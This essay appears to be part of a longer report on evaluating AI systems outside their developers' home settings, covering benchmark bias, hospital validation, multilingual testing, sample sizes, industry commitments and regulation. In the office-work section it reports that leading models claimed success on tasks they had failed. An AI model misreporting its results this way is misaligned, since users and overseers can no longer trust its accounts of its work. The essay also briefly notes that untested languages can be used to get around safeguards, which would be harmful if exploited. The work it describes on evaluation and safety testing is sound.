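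These tasks are Epoch's home setting, because its staff chose the work, decided what counted as good and graded the results. When Fable 5.1 made a cluttered graphic, Epoch compared it with a clean, simple chart by its own designer. A newspaper might also prefer the simple chart, but an engineering firm might want the extra detail. The 17 points are good evidence about which model Epoch should use, but much weaker evidence about which one a hospital or law firm should choose.

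### Easy to check, or familiar?

Agents may have become good at software because computers can check much of it automatically, not because their developers are software engineers. Developers can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that raise the score, which is harder to do with legal advice. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation and attribute the lopsided benchmarks to "methodological convenience". If they are right, a company founded by lawyers would also have started with code, and repairs would concentrate on software because most of the tests are there, regardless of who wrote them.

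Money is another possible reason. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) roughly estimates that the US has 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay gives about $226 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing. But money can't explain why management, one of the most valuable fields in Wang and colleagues' study, has so few tests.

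METR's study separates the effect of how patches are checked from the effect of familiarity fairly well, because it uses the same projects and programming language as SWE-bench. METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review agents' patches that had already passed the automatic tests. The maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, would have rejected many of them. Unfamiliarity can't explain the difference between the test results and the reviews. Maintainers have to work with the code afterwards, so they care about more than whether it passes the tests.

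The Epoch results also suggest that familiarity is not the main cause. The best models did better on clearly defined coding and data analysis than on research design and interpreting results, even though designing experiments on language models is everyday work for AI developers, probably more so than fixing old Python libraries.

Agents also do well at some work that their developers don't do. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, experts judge work on realistic tasks from a wide range of occupations. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2, now an old model, reached parity with industry professionals on it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that these tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. That limits what we can conclude about whole jobs, but it also suggests that how well agents do depends more on whether the task is clear than on whether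 their developers know the field.

Games are an even clearer case of work that a computer can check. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the strategy video game Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, so models have been trained on a lot of writing about it, but Astra also did reasonably well at the sequel, released this year. At the hardest settings, it won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel, while top human players win an estimated 85% and 95%. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but Astra also came closer to the human level in the sequel, so its performance evidently doesn't depend on training on years of advice about the game.

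Rankings of models are of limited use here, because a model can trail its rivals in software and lead them in law while still being much better at software than at law. In Kan and colleagues' test, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering. Lee found a similar pattern for its predecessor in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Neither result establishes that the model is worse at software than at other work.

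Tests of office work are the main evidence that ease of checking is not a complete explanation. The workflow company Zapier tests agents on tasks that span several business apps, and software checks every result. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* reports low scores, and in one analysis, three leading models reported success on most of the tasks they failed. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes another office test, in which Fable 5, the best model at the time, fully solved only 3% of tasks.

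Strict scoring explains some of this. If steps are independent, an agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will complete all ten only about 60% of the time. Agents are also improving at using ordinary desktop programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ease of checking therefore seems to explain more of the lead in software than familiarity does, although familiarity probably matters for details such as bash and public code. Nobody has tested the two explanations directly. A direct test would need four kinds of task that take human experts about the same time. The table uses invented success rates to show the results researchers would expect if only ease of checking mattered, and if only familiarity did.

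| Task | If only checking matters | If only familiarity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug that has automatic tests | 80% | 80% |
| Choose the structure of a new program | 50% | 80% |
| Reconcile a shop's invoices | 80% | 50% |
| Advise a tenant in a dispute | 50% | 50% |

The middle two rows matter most. People who know each field would have to grade all four kinds of work, including the bug fixes. Otherwise, the coding score would come from automatic tests, which pass some fixes that a maintainer would reject.

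Even then, a low score on invoices could just mean that developers hadn't yet built a checker for them. A developer could find out by building one, training the next few models with it and having accountants grade the results. If the models became as good at invoices as they were at code, the missing checker was probably the obstacle. If they passed the checker but accountants still rejected their work, the developer had probably misunderstood what accountants need.

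## How to test in unfamiliar settings, and who requires it

A developer who wants accountants to grade an agent's invoices has to decide how many invoices to use and how many firms to take them from. The number of cases (here, invoices) and the number of settings (firms) limit every method of testing a system outside the environments its developers know. A thousand invoices from one firm can give a precise failure rate for that firm but almost no information about another.

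### Holding out a site

The cheapest method needs no new data. A developer with records from five hospitals trains a model on data from four and tests it on data from the fifth, then repeats this until every hospital has been the test site once. Machine-learning researchers call this leave-one-site-out testing. If the model relies on a marking that one hospital puts on its X-rays, its score should drop at hospitals that don't use the marking. The developer should publish all five scores, since an average can hide one terrible result.

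The five hospitals usually resemble each other, though. They may all be teaching hospitals in one country, with scanners from the same company and diagnoses recorded under the same billing rules. Holding out one of them mainly tests whether the model works at another hospital of that kind. The developer also normally trains the final version on all five, so the exact model that goes on sale has never been tested at a new site.

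Testing on held-out languages has the same weakness. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages. Indo-European languages made up 38% of the total, so a model that does well on a held-out language may have learned from several related languages.

A model that saw the English version of a test during training can score too well on the translations. To check for this, Uppadhyay and colleagues had a language model reword each question nine times, then compared how well the tested models did on the original and reworded versions. On PAWS-X, an older test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, 67.9% of the combinations of model and language showed signs of this problem. On three newer tests the figure was 2% or less, so a test's age seems to matter a lot.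 The rewording is worse in languages with little text, so the check may miss the problem there.

### Outside data, silent trials and local checks

Before they see any results, the testers in an external validation should fix the alert threshold, the definition of the disease and the rule for which predictions count. They then run the model on the outside site's stored records and report all the cases, including those it couldn't score. Researchers at Michigan exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model this way. But external validation misses whatever the stored records leave out, such as the slow uploads at the Thai eye clinics, and it covers only one place over one period.

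In a silent trial, the system runs on live data at the site that wants to use it, but staff don't see its output. Researchers later compare that output with what happened to the patients. This catches faults in the data feed, such as a laboratory result that arrives an hour too late or a haemoglobin value in the wrong unit. It also prevents the system's alerts from affecting the outcomes used to judge it. In a live trial, nurses may respond to a correct alert by giving antibiotics early, and if the patient never becomes seriously ill, the alert looks false.

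A silent trial can't show whether clinicians would ignore the alerts or whether acting on them would help. Those were among the main problems at Penda's clinics in Nairobi.

Local validation means testing a system at the site where staff will use it, before they start and again at intervals. A hospital might first test the system on its own past records, then run a silent trial, in which staff don't act on the predictions, then choose a threshold, and afterward compare predictions with outcomes every few months. Repeated testing matters because new laboratory equipment or a change in the mix of patients can make an unchanged model perform worse. The results apply only to that hospital, and a small hospital may have too few patients to learn much.

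### Tests that local people write

The usual way to test a language model in an unfamiliar setting is to translate an English test. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined pairings of a dataset with a language and found that the dataset was translated from English in 56% of them, created in the language in 36%, and partly adapted in the rest.

A translated health test can miss what patients ask about. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India but much rarer in most Western countries, so a test written for American patients might hardly mention it.

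To write a local test instead, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Ask people who know the setting which tasks matter and which mistakes would do harm.
2. Have them write the cases in their own words, including the spellings and mixtures of languages that people type.
3. Have them decide what a good answer looks like.
4. Have native speakers grade a sample of answers by hand.
5. Compare an LLM judge with those grades, in that language, before using it on the rest.

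Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, worked with community health workers known as ASHAs on Samiksha, a set of tests for Indian health chatbots. According to Bhatia and colleagues, the workers supplied the terms people use and their preferences about answer length. A translator working from English could not have known either.

How much this helps depends on how much local people get to decide. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya's institute chose neither the models nor the measures in the joint multilingual test.

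Local tests are also hard to compare. If a model fails 8% of a test written in Nairobi and 4% of one written in Chicago, the Nairobi questions may be harder. A translated test keeps the content roughly constant, so it measures the effect of language better, but it leaves out some problems that a local test can find. A developer who has the resources for both should run both. The datasets that cover the most languages tend to be the most heavily translated, and few datasets of either kind cover safety. Uppadhyay and colleagues found only about 25 dataset-language pairs that did, nearly all in languages with plenty of text.

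### How many cases a tester needs

Suppose a system fails at a true rate *p* and the tester runs *n* independent cases. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a test finds no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of trials. Gaikwad's English test of Llama had no failures in 75 trials, so the upper bound is 3/75, or 4%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

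Comparing two settings takes more cases than most people expect. The standard approximation for the number needed in each setting is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level, which is at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.84 sets the power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist.

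| Failure rate at home | Failure rate away | Cases needed in each setting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | about 60 |
| 1% | 5% | about 280 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

A developer that wants to tell a 1% failure rate from a 5% one in each of 50 languages therefore needs about 14,000 answers, or 280 per language. At three minutes an answer, a native speaker could grade one language in 14 hours, and a large AI company can easily pay for this grading. Running 28 prompts ten times each would not be enough, because answers to the same prompt tend to fail together.

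Testing many languages also produces false alarms. Even if the model is equally safe in every language, comparing 50 languages with English at the 5% significance level will flag two or three of them on average. The simplest correction, dividing the significance level by 50, raises the number of cases needed per language from 280 to about 610. But a developer that already knows its model's English failure rate precisely, from many thousands of cases, needs only about 110 cases in another language to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 1% rate, before any such correction.

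Small clinics have a harder problem because they can't add patients to make a test larger. If a clinic sees 1,000 people a year and 2% of them have the disease a model is meant to detect, it will have 20 cases after a year. If the model catches 12 of them, the true share it catches could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Checking every three months would give the clinic only about five cases each time, but if it waits a year, the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

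Small tests are good at catching frequent failures. If a system fails one time in five, a test of 14 cases has a 96% chance of including at least one failure. Google's eye-screening system rejected about a fifth of photographs in Thailand, so a single morning at one clinic would probably have revealed the problem.

The rule of three applies to settings as well as cases, but it gives much less reassurance about settings. If a model works at all five randomly chosen hospitals, it could still fail at up to 45% of hospitals. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too crude for so few sites.) For three hospital systems, the number used to develop Epic's first sepsis model, the bound is 63%. Testing more patients at those three systems would not lower it. Developers also rarely choose sites at random, so even these bounds are optimistic.

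### Should local validation replace external validation?

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that medicine relies on the wrong test. Researchers often treat a model as safe everywhere once it passes on one or two outside datasets. They tend to choose those datasets for their availability, so the patients in them may not resemble those at the next hospital to buy the model.

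Some model inputs are biological, such as blood pressure. Others are operational, meaning that they reflect how a hospital delivers care, such as when doctors order a test. Youssef and colleagues think a model with operational inputs probably shouldn't transfer. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how that was possible. Epic's readmission model is a partial counterexample because it lost little accuracy in Lucerne, though moving a model to a Swiss hospital is probably much easier than moving it to one in Mumbai.

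A model's usefulness also depends on where it is used. Two hospitals can get the same AUC from a model but quite different benefits, because one has nurses free to respond to alerts and the other doesn't. An outside dataset has no information about whether nurses are free to respond. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the article, also cites a study that tested a mortality-prediction model at 179 American facilities. Patient data differed between the facilities, and the differences significantly affected the model's performance.

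The proposed alternative has three stages. A hospital tests the model on its own past records, runs it silently, and fine-tunes it on data from the silent trial. The hospital then keeps monitoring and updating the model. Software companies already do this routinely with their own models.

The most obvious objection to local validation is cost. When one team validates a model externally, every buyer can read the result. If 700 hospitals each validate it themselves, each pays for its own test, and many will find the same fault. A developer could also use the argument for local validation to sell a poorly tested model and leave its customers to find out whether it works.

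Small samples are a more serious problem. A few dozen cases can be far too few to show that a model is safe, though Youssef and colleagues may well be right that even a little local data can be valuable for adapting it. A hospital that fine-tunes the model on patients from the silent trial also needs new patients to test the result, and a clinic with 20 cases a year doesn't have them.

Some sites have nobody to do the work. Comparing predictions with outcomes takes electronic records, an analyst and a doctor who can settle unclear cases. Evidence from outside medicine suggests that other fields need people too. For *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers and experts behind eight AI projects in seven countries, including India, Kenya and Colombia. They concluded that people's work mattered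 more to safe and effective results than technical expertise alone. Interviews can't measure how much more, and all eight projects were already in use, so the study didn't cover any that failed for lack of staff.

Youssef and colleagues recommend that a site without data run a pilot rather than just adopt a model that did well on similar patients. They say that nobody has a validated way to measure how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients can differ in equipment and workflow. This is good advice for a hospital that can run a pilot, but a clinic that can't must realistically either trust evidence from elsewhere or go without the model.

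The history of Epic's sepsis model, one of their main examples, supports both sides. Epic did move to tuning the model at each hospital, but it did so after an external validation had exposed the model's poor performance, as external validation is meant to do. Local testing could also have missed the problem if it measured the wrong thing. A hospital that counted every prediction up to discharge, the most lenient rule that Kamran and colleagues tried at Michigan, would have got a reassuring result from its own patients.

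Recurring local validation should therefore not entirely replace external validation. External validation by a few well-staffed hospitals is a cheap way to reject bad models, and it can catch mistakes in how a developer measured success. After that, even a small site can check for gross failures with a few dozen cases. Recurring validation makes most sense at large hospitals, or for groups of small ones that pool their results. But pooling assumes that the hospitals are alike, which local validation was meant to avoid assuming.

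### Testing more widely or using the system less

If a developer has tested a system in ten settings and customers want it in fifty, the developer can test it in the other forty or keep it out of them, as Waymo did when it narrowed its operational design domain (ODD) to avoid fast roads at risk of flooding. Restriction is quicker, and it protects against failures that nobody has thought of. But it only works if the system or its operator can tell when the system has left the tested settings. This is easy when the limit is a hospital's address, but the software may not be able to distinguish a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses from any other patient.

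People in the excluded settings lose any benefit the system would have brought, so whether to exclude them depends on what they have now. Thailand's eye-screening programme was missing most people with diabetes, so even a system of uncertain accuracy could be an improvement, as long as nurses tell patients with a clear result to come back if their sight gets worse. With police face recognition, by contrast, a person from a group with a high false match rate gets little of the benefit and risks a wrongful arrest, so that person loses very little if the system is restricted.

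Chatbots are somewhere in between. A company that blocked Swahili would close off a possible way around its English safeguards, but it would also shut out everyone who wanted to ask in Swahili about a sick child or a school application. A milder option is to switch off only the chatbot's riskiest functions, such as making payments, in languages that nobody has tested.

If the market decides, wider testing will reach the biggest groups first. The 280 cases cost about the same for a language with 100 million speakers as for one with 100,000. If they cost $10,000 (an invented figure), that is a hundredth of a cent per speaker for the larger language and ten cents for the smaller. Restricting a system to places where it has been tested can make this gap permanent, because the system collects no data where nobody uses it, and without data it stays untested there. Silent trials can prevent this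 by letting a developer collect evidence from a new setting before anyone depends on the answers.

### What AI companies have promised

On February 19, 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, AI companies signed two voluntary commitments, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes one as a promise to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South. The other is to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use the companies' systems.

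Only the testing commitment is aimed at home-turf bias, but the usage commitment could help too. To work out a deployed failure rate, a tester needs to know what share of use happens in each setting (the *d* in the earlier arithmetic). The usage commitment's stated purpose is to inform policy on jobs and skills, so companies may never break the figures down by language. If they did, outsiders could compare the languages people use with the ones developers test.

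Companies have a lot of freedom in how they comply. Lokmat Times reports that the text gives them flexibility in choosing tools and evaluation methods. The minister's speech, in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), set no deadline, minimum number of languages or measure of success. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Bhatia and colleagues worry that the commitments could turn into box-checking, and want companies to publish detailed results and give independent testers access.

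Anthropic says in a progress report updated on July 23, 2026, that it publishes multilingual benchmark results in its system cards and that its tests "increasingly use natively authored prompts" and native speakers' judgement. The report doesn't list the languages or give the number of natively authored prompts, so the size of the increase is unclear.

Some of the relevant work was also under way when the companies signed. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic opens Bengaluru office and announces new partnerships across India* carries a press release from the same month, in which Anthropic says it is building tests on farming and law with Indian non-profits and intends to make them public. Public tests would be more useful than a general statement, because other people could run them on other companies' models.

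The best figures on reporting are too early to use in judging the commitments. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found multilingual safety tests in four: Cohere's Tiny Aya and Command A, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four came out before the New Delhi announcement. The earlier survey by Yong and colleagues found them in five of 24, but it used different models and criteria, so the two counts can't show a trend. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI promises to track progress on the summit commitments, which would help if it repeats the same count every year.

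More detailed advice comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), published in July, deals with tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It suggests that developers sort languages into three tiers:

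- Full testing in a set of priority languages, chosen for their number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, and variety in language families and scripts.
- Basic testing in some additional languages.
- A minimum level of safety, with some targeted research, in low-resource languages.

Coverage should be broader for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can pick any language, even one that few people use with the model, while ordinary users are limited to the languages they speak. But the brief doesn't assign languages to tiers or define the minimum. A developer could claim to meet it with 20 test cases per language, which is too few to rule out a failure rate of 14%.

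The Frontier Model Forum also recommends testing the model separately from the finished product, so that developers can tell whether a failure lies in the model or in the filters around it. It advises them to check LLM judges in each language and to report results by language instead of as one total. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published two months after the brief, still gave one combined failure rate for seven languages. That rate came from tests of general harmful requests, which the brief doesn't cover, but the reason for separate figures is the same. Following the brief is voluntary.

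### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the binding law closest to the problem. Article 10(4) covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. The data must, as far as the system's intended purpose requires, take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use it. Article 42 adds an incentive by presuming that a system complies with Article 10(4) if it has been trained and tested on data that reflect that setting.

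However, the provider states the intended purpose, so the law allows it to restrict use instead of widening its tests. A company that sells a system only for use in German hospitals, for example, doesn't need data from Portugal. Article 10(4) also doesn't specify how many sites or cases to test. A provider could test in the right country with 75 cases and still have the 4% problem.

None of this applies yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Duties for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Some companies may be preparing early, but the article can't yet have required anyone to change a test.

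The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers that run a clinical investigation to do so in a clinical environment that represents normal use of the device in its intended patients. Under that rule, a trial in a quiet, well-lit research clinic would be hard to justify for a device meant for a crowded one. But many AI devices reach the market based on stored data, without a new clinical investigation.

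In the United States, a manufacturer that applies for the strictest form of device approval using only foreign data must show that the data apply to American patients and medical practice. Most AI devices go through an easier process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance that recommends test data representing the intended patients, but guidance isn't binding. No general rule requires a hospital to validate a device on its own patients before using it.

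Some prediction models have reached hospitals without any such review. The FDA first authorised an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis in April 2024, six years after Epic had released its model. From January 2025, a separate rule required vendors of certified record systems to tell hospitals how they had validated their prediction models, including on outside data. The rule required only disclosure, so a vendor that had done no external validation could comply by saying so. In December 2025, the US health department proposed dropping the requirement.

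The United States has no federal approval step for automated vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, and NHTSA acts on defects after they appear. California requires companies to test their vehicles under controlled conditions before testing them on public roads, and those conditions must simulate each operational design domain (ODD), the conditions a vehicle is designed to drive in, as closely as practicable. The EU requires approval for automated driving systems, and manufacturers must show that a system is safe within the ODD they declare.

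These rules make companies test, but within conditions the companies themselves describe. Waymo's approved description covered all rain, but this did not ensure its cars could handle a flooded road. California's regulator has had a clearer effect on where the cars drive, since its freeway order led Waymo to stop freeway rides in other states too.
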